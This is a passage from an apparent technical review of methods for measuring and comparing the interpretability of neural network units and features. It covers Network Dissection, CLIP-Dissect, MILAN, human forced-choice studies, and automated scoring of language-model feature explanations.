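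Dividing the number of unique detectors by the number of units changes the ranking. Zhou and colleagues report that VGG has the highest ratio, ahead of ResNet. They prefer the raw count because it better reflects the variety of concepts a network covers, though they acknowledge that it might favour large networks. The ratio favours small networks. Widening AlexNet's layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors, so the ratio must fall as extra units repeat concepts. The raw count is better for comparing the range of concepts in a layer, and the ratio for comparing how often a unit adds a new concept, but neither gives an overall ranking.

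The concept list can also favour one network over another. A unit that responds to the corner of a room is not counted, because Broden has no such label. A unit can also be too specific to count. Suppose that 3% of the dog pixels in the collection belong to poodles, and a unit marks every poodle and nothing else. Its IoU with "dog" is 0.03, which is below the cut-off, so the method does not count it. Thirty units that each mark a different, larger group of dogs might all pass, but they would add only one unique detector.

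This affects the comparison between Places and ImageNet. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) found in *CLIP-Dissect* that Broden's labels directly include 267 of the 365 scene classes in Places365, but not ImageNet's class names. More than a hundred ImageNet classes are dog breeds. Networks trained on Places may well contain a wider range of detectors, but Broden's labels are also better suited to identifying what those networks have learned.

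The threshold for the mask causes a less obvious problem, because it limits the IoU that common concepts can reach. The limit below is a calculation from the definition and not a result from either paper. Suppose the mask covers 0.5% of the scored pixels and the concept covers a larger fraction *p*. The overlap cannot be larger than the mask, and the union cannot be smaller than the concept, so

IoU ≤ 0.005/*p*.

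| Share of scored pixels with the concept | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.02 |

A unit cannot count as a detector for a concept that covers 12.5% or more of the pixels, even if every pixel it marks is correct. This is clearest for colours. Every pixel has one of 11 colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels, and a unit's score for it cannot exceed about 0.055.

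For most other concepts the limit is only approximate, because the threshold comes from all images but the method sums IoU only over those with at least one label from the concept's category. If these images contain half of all the pixels and the unit's whole mask falls within them, the mask covers 1% of their pixels and the limit doubles. Enlarging the activations can also change the size of the mask slightly.

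Experiments by Zhou and colleagues fit this account. They varied the share of activations that the mask keeps in one layer of AlexNet from 0.25% to 4%. Larger masks matched more units to general concepts such as colours and textures. At the usual threshold, one unit responded to paintings and another to horses, but both matched "brown" best when the mask was large. The researchers chose a small mask to reveal specific concepts. Bau and colleagues reported that the order of the networks did not depend on the IoU cut-off, but the cut-off is a separate setting from mask size. A network whose units respond to sky, walls or broad areas of colour could still score lower than one whose units respond equally well to small objects.

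Network Dissection scores are therefore most informative when the networks being compared have the same architecture and layer width, and when the concept list covers both networks' concepts equally well. The comparisons between training tasks in AlexNet nearly meet the first condition, but the ranking of architectures does not. Tests with people have found no general tendency for more accurate networks to have more understandable units.

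### Replacing the fixed labels

Pixel labels are expensive, so later methods let researchers describe units without them. Oikarinen and Weng use CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and texts to give matching pairs similar representations. Their method, CLIP-Dissect, needs a collection of unlabelled images and a list of words, and the two can come from different places. It has three steps:

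1. Use CLIP to calculate how well each word matches each image.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record the unit's average activation over each image.
3. Give the unit the word whose matches best fit its pattern of activations.

CLIP-Dissect's default list of concepts contains 20,000 common English words. Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels on output units, whose correct label is the name of a class. When both methods chose from Broden's concepts, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 58% of the units in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, and Network Dissection named 44%. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

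The labels depend heavily on the images. When the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet were labelled from the 1,000 class names, accuracy was 95.0% using ImageNet photographs, 70.5% using Broden and 46.2% using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. A comparison between networks trained on different data could therefore favour the one whose training data most resembled the test images.

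CLIP-Dissect also does not provide a natural replacement for the count of detectors. It always finds a best word, even for a unit that matches nothing well, so a researcher would need a cut-off on the matching score. But the score that worked best is not on a common scale. Leaving out some refinements, it is

log *p*(word | images that excite the unit) − λ log *p*(word),

where λ is a constant. The subtraction lowers the scores of words that fit almost anything, and Oikarinen and Weng estimate *p*(word) by averaging over the other units they are studying. Suppose the same dog-detecting unit appears in two networks, one with 60 other dog detectors and one with two. "Dog" gets a lower score in the network with 60, although the unit behaves identically. This does little harm when choosing a label within one layer, but it makes a shared cut-off unreliable.

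*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which generates phrases to describe units rather than choosing labels from a list. For about 20,000 units from seven networks, the researchers showed people the image regions that activated each unit most strongly and collected three descriptions per unit. They then trained one model to predict descriptions from image regions and another to estimate how common a description is. For a new unit, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most strongly, generates 50 candidate phrases and selects one that is likely for these regions but not common across all units. It can produce descriptions such as "splashes of water", which has no clear equivalent in Broden.

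MILAN's phrases were closer to human descriptions than Network Dissection's labels on all four networks in the comparison. Agreement was scored by similarity of meaning between texts, and on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.24. But the quality of MILAN's descriptions varied with the network. When the researchers trained MILAN on 90% of a network's units and tested it on the rest, the score ranged from 0.28 for a ResNet to 0.52 for a network that generates images. Differences between the phrases for two networks could therefore come from MILAN rather than from the networks. *CoSy* (2024), which proposes a way to evaluate descriptions of units, notes that MILAN's reliance on its own set of human descriptions limits its use on other tasks.

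Free text also makes counting harder, because someone has to decide whether "dogs", "dog faces" and "animals with fur" are one concept or three. That decision could change which network is counted as having more concepts.

### Dissecting audio networks

Sound has no established equivalent of Broden, and software that marks when each sound occurs in a recording recognises relatively few kinds of sound. Wu, Lin and Weng (2024), in *AND*, avoided the problem by turning recordings into text. Their method, Audio Network Dissection, works as follows:

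1. **Captioning.** A language model that accepts audio writes a description of each clip.
2. **Matching.** CLIP's text encoder measures how similar each caption is to each concept in a list. The method gives a unit the concept whose similarities best fit the unit's activations across the clips.
3. **Summarising.** A second language model lists what the captions of the five clips that most excite the unit have in common, and does the same for the five that excite it least. The method deletes any point from the first list that closely resembles one in the second. If both lists mention the absence of background noise, for example, that point goes.

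A final step extracts words about sound from the summary, such as "loud" or "high-pitched".

Wu and colleagues tested the method on three networks that classify everyday sounds into 50 classes. AST learned from labels throughout. The other two began as BEATs, a network that learns without labels by predicting hidden parts of recordings. The researchers then trained all the layers of one on the labelled sounds, and only the last layer of the other. The matching step correctly named 100% of the output units in AST, 76% in the BEATs with all layers trained and 58% in the BEATs with only the last layer trained. The networks' classification accuracies followed the same order, at 95%, 90% and 85%. Wu and colleagues explain that a network's mistakes put misleading activations into the match, so the method labels a less accurate network's units less reliably.

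Units in middle layers are harder to check. One AST unit responded most to church bells, an alarm clock, clapping and a creaking door. The matching step chose "bell-ringers crucifying" from a large list of sound concepts. The summary mentioned loud, clear sounds but also high-quality recording and possible use in video games. Wu and colleagues rated the descriptions of 120 AST units themselves, because small trials with crowdworkers had given unsatisfactory results. The summaries averaged 3.49 out of 5 and the matched concepts 3.24.

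Removing units was a more demanding test, and the matched concepts did poorly. Removing the AST units matched to a class of sound lowered confidence by 7.18 on that class and by 7.41 on the other classes. Removing units chosen from the words in their summaries lowered confidence by 10.73 on the target class and by 6.83 on the others. So a method that labelled every output unit correctly did not identify the middle-layer units that mattered for a particular class.

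Wu and colleagues compared how many units were polysemantic by grouping the sentences in the captions into 11 clusters by meaning. They called a unit interpretable if at least four of its top five clips had a caption with a sentence in the same cluster, and polysemantic otherwise. The share of polysemantic units fell from the early to the deep layers of AST. In BEATs, it stayed about the same across layers when the network was frozen, but fell in the deeper layers when the network was fully retrained. When the researchers trained and tested the networks on ten music genres instead, no more than 20% of units were polysemantic under the same rule. The difference between AST and the frozen BEATs reappeared when all five clips had to share a cluster.

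Comparing the two versions of BEATs gives better evidence about supervision than comparing either with AST, which also differs in architecture and initial training. But even in this comparison, the clusters come from the same kinds of sound that the retrained version learned to classify. A unit in the frozen version might respond consistently to a property that the captions don't mention.

The rule also needs a baseline for how often unrelated clips pass by chance. If each caption touched four of the 11 clusters at random, for example, more than half of all sets of five unrelated clips would pass the test for interpretability. The real chance rate depends on the captions, and researchers could estimate it by applying the rule to random clips. Without that estimate, the differences between networks are easier to trust than the share of polysemantic units in any one network.

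### Sanity checks on the scores

These methods all need a score for how well a description fits a unit, and many common scores cannot distinguish a correct description from one much too broad or narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed this for scores used in 19 earlier studies. It expresses each score as a comparison between two lists, one with the unit's activations and one recording whether the concept is present in each input.

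If a unit responds only to pets and is shown pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it is active for the first three. One common evaluation measures the share of activating pictures that fit a description, which Oikarinen and colleagues call recall. Both "pet" and "animal" score 1. They define precision as the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the unit, and "dog", "cat" and "pet" all score 1. IoU gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog", 0.5 to "animal" and 0.33 to "cat", so only the correct description scores 1.

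The researchers turned this example into two tests. They started from a correct or best-matching concept for each unit and either deleted half of its labels at random or added random ones until it had twice as many. A good score should fall in both cases. They asked how often it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and required this for more than 90% of units, both on real networks and in simulations. The results on real vision and language networks included these:

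| Score | Fell when half the labels were missing | Fell when the labels were doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

AUC is the chance that the concept is more evident in an input that activates the unit than in one that does not. The forced-choice test in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* resembles AUC. Only five of the 18 scores passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (a combination of precision and recall) and a measure based on the trade-off between precision and recall. Results were inconclusive for the family of scores that includes those behind CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, because whether it passed depended on its settings.

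Most failures came from rare concepts. When a unit is active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall can detect the added labels. When it is active on very few, as sparse autoencoder features often are, accuracy hardly changes when labels are added, because most inputs neither activate the unit nor show the concept. Sampling can also make a good score fail, as the last row of the table shows. To save money, researchers often test a unit on a sample in which half the inputs are those that activate it most and half are random, which makes correlation behave more like recall.

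Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient. They therefore also tested how well the scores separated correct from incorrect descriptions of units with known functions, such as output units. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, and IoU scored 0.81. IoU counts each activation as either on or off, which discards information, and no single threshold suits every unit. Network Dissection's formula therefore holds up better than many later alternatives, but its fixed 0.5% threshold remains a weakness. These tests also don't establish that a score is comparable across networks, because a score can rank the right description first for every unit and still give systematically lower values to common concepts than to rare ones.

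Human judgments can avoid some of the limits of automatic labels, but most evaluations have asked people only about the inputs that activate a unit most, and so measured recall. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) developed a way to collect judgments on other inputs too, while reducing the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720. It compared five methods for describing units in vision networks and found that Linear Explanations performed best by a sizeable margin. At that price, researchers could also afford to compare networks by applying one description method to several of them and having people check whether its descriptions are equally accurate for each.

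## Testing whether people can predict what a feature responds to

A person who understands a unit should be able to predict which new inputs will activate it, even if no word describes what those inputs have in common. Researchers can count correct predictions for units in several networks and compare the totals. This method doesn't require a fixed list of concepts, but the result depends on how people arrive at their answers.

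### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed a forced-choice test for channels of InceptionV1. A trial has four steps:

1. Show nine images that excite the channel strongly on one side of the screen, and nine that excite it weakly on the other. These reference images are either photographs or synthetic images from feature visualisation.
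2. Show two new photographs in the middle, one from each extreme of the channel's activations.
3. Ask the participant which of the two excites the channel more, and how confident they are on a scale from 1 to 3.
4. Reveal the right answer.

Random guessing would score 50%, and people who saw no reference images scored close to that. The ten participants in the main experiment scored 82% with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, and they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline for the synthetic images.

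A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between lay people and people who knew about convolutional networks. Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen channels with channels picked for being easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on the picked channels, but the difference was not significant. Because the experiment was so small, this shows only that picking interpretable channels did not have a large effect.

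The researchers designed the test to measure the best performance people could achieve. They took the new photographs from the extremes, where the difference should be easiest to see. Extra reference images raised scores from 73% with one strongly exciting photograph to 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly exciting ones. Three participants said the weakly exciting images were important to their decisions. The researchers were often surprised that people had found the right answer, and could not explain how participants had done it.

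### Nine networks with similar scores

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* used this test to compare nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had the same architecture but different training. For example, one ResNet-50 was trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and another on 400 million captioned images from the web.

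The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units across all conditions, and 76,000 of those responses passed their checks for attention and reliability.

Every network scored roughly 80% with photographs as references. Most differences between pairs of networks were not statistically significant, and no network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. The newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer designs scored lower.

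The study could not have detected small differences between networks. In a pilot, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With 84 units per network, the 95% interval for the difference between two networks is roughly ±4.5 points. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from scale, but it does not reliably rank the nine networks.

The networks' ranking also depended on the reference images. With synthetic images, a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input scored significantly higher than every other network tested except GoogLeNet. It had no such advantage with photographs.

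The researchers then made the task harder for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and the one trained on captions. They asked about photographs near the 99th percentile of a unit's activations and the corresponding low end, instead of the most extreme ones. Scores fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Units that were easy in the original task were not reliably easy in this one. A score of 80% in the original task therefore shows that people can often recognise what activates a unit most, but is much weaker evidence that they understand its usual behaviour.

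### Finding the right answer by elimination

The control experiment by Colin and colleagues showed that people can score above 50% by using the weakly exciting images to rule out the wrong answer. For example, if those images all show corn and one of the two new photographs does too, a participant can choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

The images that replaced the strongly exciting ones ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation. The 60.0% for ResNet-50 came from 62 people and 2,480 trials, with a 95% interval from 58.1% to 62.0%. The 53.6% for ViT-B/32 came from 46 people and 1,840 trials, with an interval from 51.3% to 55.9%.

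Subtracting these baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead, but subtraction is not the only reasonable correction. Suppose people understand a fraction *k* of the units and always answer correctly for those, and that for the rest they score at the baseline *b*. The expected score is then

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*, so *k* = (score − *b*)/(1 − *b*).

This divides the improvement over the baseline by the room left for improvement. It gives almost the same result for both networks:

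| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above the baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Share of the available room | 0.575 | 0.569 |

Neither correction justifies ranking the networks. Moving a baseline within its interval changes the last row by about 0.02, far more than the gap between the networks, and the published scores are uncertain too. People may also have used elimination more often once the other images stopped helping. If so, the control overstates the role of elimination in the original task. The experiment shows that raw scores from the forced-choice test are not on a common scale, but it does not show that ViT-B/32 is the more understandable network. Each of the other seven networks would need its own baseline.

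### Replacing people with a measure of image similarity

Testing every unit with people is too expensive, since covering GoogLeNet alone would cost about $25,000. Automatic substitutes have a mixed record. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* compared explanation methods on a single network and found that automatic scores did not reflect how useful the explanations were to people.

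Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), automated the forced-choice test itself. Their Machine Interpretability Score replaces the participant with DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that its developers fitted to human judgments. Call the strongly and weakly exciting new photographs *q*⁺ and *q*⁻, and the two sets of reference images *E*⁺ and *E*⁻. Let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity between a photograph and the images in a set. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

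*p* = σ(α[(*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)) − (*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻))]).

The function σ turns any number into a probability and maps 0 to 0.5. The constant α controls how quickly the probability rises, and the researchers set it using 5% of the units that people had already judged. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 trials.

The score closely matched the existing human results. Its correlation with them was 0.80 for individual units, and the researchers estimated that noise in the human scores would limit any measure to about 0.82. For average scores in the 14 experimental conditions, the correlation was 0.98. There were more conditions than networks because two of the nine networks appeared in more than one version of the task. Differences in difficulty between versions may account for part of the 0.98 correlation, so it is weaker evidence that the score can order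 networks that people find about equally hard.

A new experiment gave stronger evidence about units. The researchers calculated scores for units of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had tested, then chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network. The 236 participants found it easier to predict what the high-scoring units respond to than to do so for randomly chosen units, and harder for the low-scoring units, as expected from the scores.

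Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. The best units were about equally easy to interpret in every network. Most of the difference between networks came from their worst units, and some networks had a distinct group of units that scored near chance. A network with an average of 0.80 can therefore have many clear units and a minority that are almost impossible to interpret.

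More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50, its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training photographs, then declined as accuracy improved. The early peak was higher than the average of any of the 835 finished networks. The researchers suggest that training first produces detectors for colours and simple shapes, which people understand easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a high score may indicate that a network has learned only simple features.

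Even before training, the average was above 0.5, so chance in the forced-choice task is not the score of a network that has learned nothing. The formula also rewards elimination. Its terms can be rearranged as

[*s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁺)] + [*s*(*q*⁻, *E*⁻) − *s*(*q*⁺, *E*⁻)].

The left bracket measures how well the strongly exciting images identify the right photograph, and the right bracket measures how well the weakly exciting images rule out the wrong one. For example, if the brackets were 0.20 and 0.15 and α were 6, *p* would be 0.89. If the strongly exciting images carried no information, the left bracket would be 0, but *p* would still be 0.71.

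The ranking of 835 networks and its relationship with accuracy could therefore partly reflect how often elimination works in each network. Researchers could easily check this by repeating the calculation with middle-ranked images in place of *E*⁺, which would give each network its own baseline.

Scoring sparse autoencoder features instead of units could also affect the ranking. In one GoogLeNet layer, units averaged 0.912 and autoencoder features scored about the same. In one ResNet-50 layer, units averaged 0.854, but features from an autoencoder with ten times as many entries reached 0.922. GoogLeNet's clear lead over ResNet-50 in these layers disappears when features are scored instead of units.

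### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with tasks that participants cannot solve by ruling out options, and tested features instead of units. They compared six vision transformers. ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, trained on broad collections of data for use in many tasks, and are about the size of ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

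The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each network, using about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. Each autoencoder had ten times as many features as the layer had dimensions and kept the 38 most active for each image patch.

The 559 photographs that all the networks shared came from different broad classes. The researchers excluded features that were active on more than 10% of patches. Three features per photograph gave 1,677 trials per network. Some features were important for several photographs, so there were fewer different features than trials, ranging from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B.

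For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activated it strongly and a heat map for each photograph. The heat maps came from RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. In one task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. In the other, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Of about 440 people recruited, 377 passed the checks, and the analysis used about 13,400 of their responses.

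The score for a click depends on the heat map of the new photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels whose heat is no greater than at the clicked pixel, and *m* the share whose heat is no greater than the average. The score, which the researchers call localizability, is

*s* = 0.5*p*/*m* if *p* < *m*, and

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5(*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise.

Suppose a feature responds to a small area, so that 80% of the pixels have below-average heat and *m* is 0.8. A click at the 90th percentile scores 0.75. If the heat were spread more evenly and *m* were 0.5, a click at the same percentile would score 0.9.

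A click on a pixel of average heat always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But clicks scattered evenly over the image have an expected score of 0.75 − 0.5*m*, which varies by feature. For a feature with *m* = 0.5, half of these clicks would land below the average heat, and the expected score is 0.5. For one with *m* = 0.8, 80% would land below it, and the expected score is 0.35.

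This puts features that respond to small areas at some disadvantage. Since the networks with more of those features also scored higher, correcting for random clicks would probably widen the gaps. However, someone who knows nothing about a feature is likely to click on the main object rather than at random, and many important features may respond there. Asking people to click without showing them any explanation would measure the baseline for such guesses.

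Colin and colleagues scored the written descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is the average similarity, measured with a version of CLIP, between a description and image patches cut from around the feature's strongest response in the nine photographs. Descriptions paired with patches from unrelated features averaged 0.19. Agreement is the average similarity in meaning between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language network. This part of the study used about 300 features per network.

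| Network | Clicks (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Raw plausibility scores are nearly the same across models, but their margins over the baseline differ proportionally more. SigLIP's margin is 0.063, about a quarter smaller than ViT-S's 0.084.

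The measures gave broadly similar rankings, although people pointed in one task and wrote in the other. This agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because both tasks used the same autoencoders and showed people the same kinds of image and heat map.

### Focused features and confident observers

The networks with the highest scores also had features that responded to smaller areas. Colin and colleagues measured this with the Hoyer index of each heat map:

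*H* = (√*n* − *L*₁/*L*₂)/(√*n* − 1).

Here *n* is the number of pixels, *L*₁ is the sum of the pixels' absolute values and *L*₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. *H* is 0 if all pixels have the same heat and 1 if all the heat is in one pixel. A four-pixel map with two equally hot pixels and two at zero has an *H* of about 0.59. *H* does not depend on position, so it is the same whether the hot pixels are neighbours or in opposite corners.

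Averaged over each network's features, *H* correlated at 0.91 with the click score, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The paper calls these rank correlations, but six untied ranks cannot produce those values, so they are probably ordinary correlations.

DINOv3 fits the pattern. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on clicks. The two networks also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of locality.

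One explanation is that a feature confined to a small area gives people something definite to look at. But the heat maps used to measure locality also determined the correct place to click and served as hints in both tasks. If RISE produces blurrier maps for some networks, those networks' features would appear less local and people would find them harder to interpret, even if the features were equally clear.

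*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* reports that neither the local contrast of a unit's activations nor how rarely they occurred predicted the unit's score. This suggests that locality is not a generally reliable way to find understandable units. It does not refute a link between network averages, because the study used a different task and compared units within networks.

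Colin and colleagues also compared the networks with human judgments of similarity. Networks scored higher on interpretability if they agreed with people about broad categories, such as how similar a buffalo is to a spider, though this link was significant in one dataset but not in another. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as those between species of butterfly, was not significantly related to interpretability.

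People's confidence poorly predicted how the networks compared. Observers were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. A study that only asked people how well they understood the features would have ranked DINOv2 first.

Within a single network, confidence can still help predict whether an answer is right. In the forced-choice study, confident answers were more often right for almost all the networks when the references were photographs, but for at most two networks when the references were synthetic. A researcher could therefore use confidence to find promising features in one network, but would need to check it against accuracy for each type of explanation.

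### How much the results depend on heat maps, autoencoders and CLIP

When Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with heat maps from a second method, HSIC, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell from second place to fourth, below DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP ranked low with both methods. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.71. Rescoring cannot remove the influence of the RISE maps that people saw before clicking.

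Differences in how well the autoencoders reproduced each layer do not explain the results. The autoencoders captured between 71% and 90% of the variance. SigLIP had the highest figure but was one of the lowest-scoring networks. ViT-S and ViT-B had nearly identical figures, but their click scores differed by 5.7 points.

The features were less stable. The researchers trained a second autoencoder for each network from a different random start and found similar features in it for 84% of DINOv2's features, but for only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's. When they counted only the matched features, both supervised networks still scored higher than all four foundation models. However, CLIP's lead over SigLIP fell from 8.3 points to 2.1, so much of it came from features that another training run might not have produced.

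Using CLIP to score plausibility could favour descriptions of CLIP's own features. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with six other networks that match images to text. In every case, both supervised networks scored higher than the four foundation models, and SigLIP came last, even when SigLIP did the scoring. CLIP's rank was less stable. It had the highest score of the foundation models in the main analysis, but it scored well below both DINO networks when BLIP did the scoring.

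These checks support the two supervised networks' general advantage on plausibility more firmly than they support any exact ranking. However, they cover only features that matter for classifying ImageNet photographs. ImageNet supplied the data for the autoencoders, the pictures in the test and the classification task used to decide which features were important. This may favour networks that learned from labelled photographs. A comparison using medical scans or street scenes could select different features, and the foundation models might do better.

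### Adapting the tests to sound and text

All of these experiments used images. Borowski and colleagues reviewed earlier work with human participants and also found studies on text and tables, but those tested whether people could predict a network's final decisions, not its internal activations. Zimmermann and colleagues left extending their automatic score to language models for future work. In the studies of BERT units and audio units described earlier, people looked for patterns or rated descriptions, but did not have to predict how a unit would respond to a new input.

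The forced-choice test would be slow for sound. Eighteen reference clips and two new ones, each lasting ten seconds, take 200 seconds to play. Testing 84 units with 30 people each would require 140 hours of listening for one network. Shorter clips would reduce the listening time, but they might cut out the rhythm or sequence of sounds that a unit responds to.

Text is quicker to go through, and researchers could adapt the clicking task by asking people to mark the word where they expect a feature to be most active. A random guess would be right 10% of the time in a ten-word sentence and 2.5% of the time in a forty-word one, so researchers would have to correct for chance separately in each sentence. Asking people to choose between two whole sentences would avoid this correction and the problem of networks splitting words differently. But if people also saw examples that barely activate the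 feature, researchers would again have to measure, for each network, how often people can find the right answer by elimination.

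## Scoring machine-written explanations of language-model features

A single layer of a language network can yield more than 100,000 sparse autoencoder features, far too many for people to test. Researchers therefore use one language model to describe each feature and another to predict from the description when the feature is active. The feature's automated interpretability score measures how accurate these predictions are. The average score over many features depends not only on the network but also on the models that write and check the descriptions, the text given to them and the autoencoder.

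### Predicting activations from an explanation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure for single units of GPT-2 XL, a network with 1.5 billion weights. They used the much larger GPT-4 to write and check the explanations:

1. Run a large collection of text through the network and find the excerpts that activate the unit most.
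2. Show these excerpts and their activations to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short explanation of what the unit responds to.
3. Give the explanation and some further text to another language model, the simulator, which predicts an activation for every token without seeing the real ones.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations across all the tokens. This is the score.

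Suppose a feature responds to "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The numbers below are invented.

| | don't | stop | now | the | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word *stop*" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Predicted from "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first explanation's score is the correlation between the two rows. Once each row's average is subtracted from its entries, the token-by-token products of the two rows add up to 53.3, and the rows' sums of squares are 53.3 and 133.3. The correlation is therefore 53.3/√(53.3 × 133.3), or about 0.63. The second explanation scores 1. Predicting 10 instead of 8 does not lower the score, because correlation ignores scale.

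If the last word were "left" instead of "stop", both explanations would score 1. The research group EleutherAI, which uses the same feature as an example, warns that simulation favours explanations that are too broad. The usual test text, a mix of top-activating and random excerpts, makes this worse, because few of these excerpts would contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it.

Most units still scored poorly. In its summary of the same title, OpenAI reports that just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 units, about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give an average score of 0.147 for the units in layer 10. When Bills and colleagues searched the same layer for directions that were easy to explain, the average rose to 0.718.

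Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, which replaces the unit's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the network's output changes. It took too much computation for routine use, so they relied on correlation as a reasonable substitute. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later audited their explanations and found that even those with the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal efficacy.

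### Detection, fuzzing and SAEBench

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced the prediction of exact activations with yes-or-no questions. A sparse autoencoder feature is zero on almost all text, so knowing whether it is active captures most of its behaviour. In detection scoring, a language model reads the explanation and several excerpts, then predicts which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. An explanation that names the right word but misses its context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

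In one version of detection, EleutherAI drew five activating excerpts from each tenth of the feature's range of activations and added 20 random excerpts that did not activate it. A scorer that labeled every excerpt as activating would be right on 50 of the 70. EleutherAI therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on activating excerpts and its accuracy on non-activating ones, which gives that scorer 50%.

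At July 2024 prices, scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini cost about $125 by detection or fuzzing and $4,700 by simulation. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, so the two would not always rank features in the same order. In fuzzing, the scorer usually failed to identify examples where the wrong tokens were marked.

The code for this pipeline, now called Delphi, is public, and many later studies use it or something similar. Paulo and colleagues also identified features that the pipeline handles badly. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the network produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. They proposed another score that rates an explanation by how well it fits the text a network writes when the feature is altered. Because a strong enough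 alteration forces the same output every time, and such output is easy to explain, they compare alterations of equal strength.

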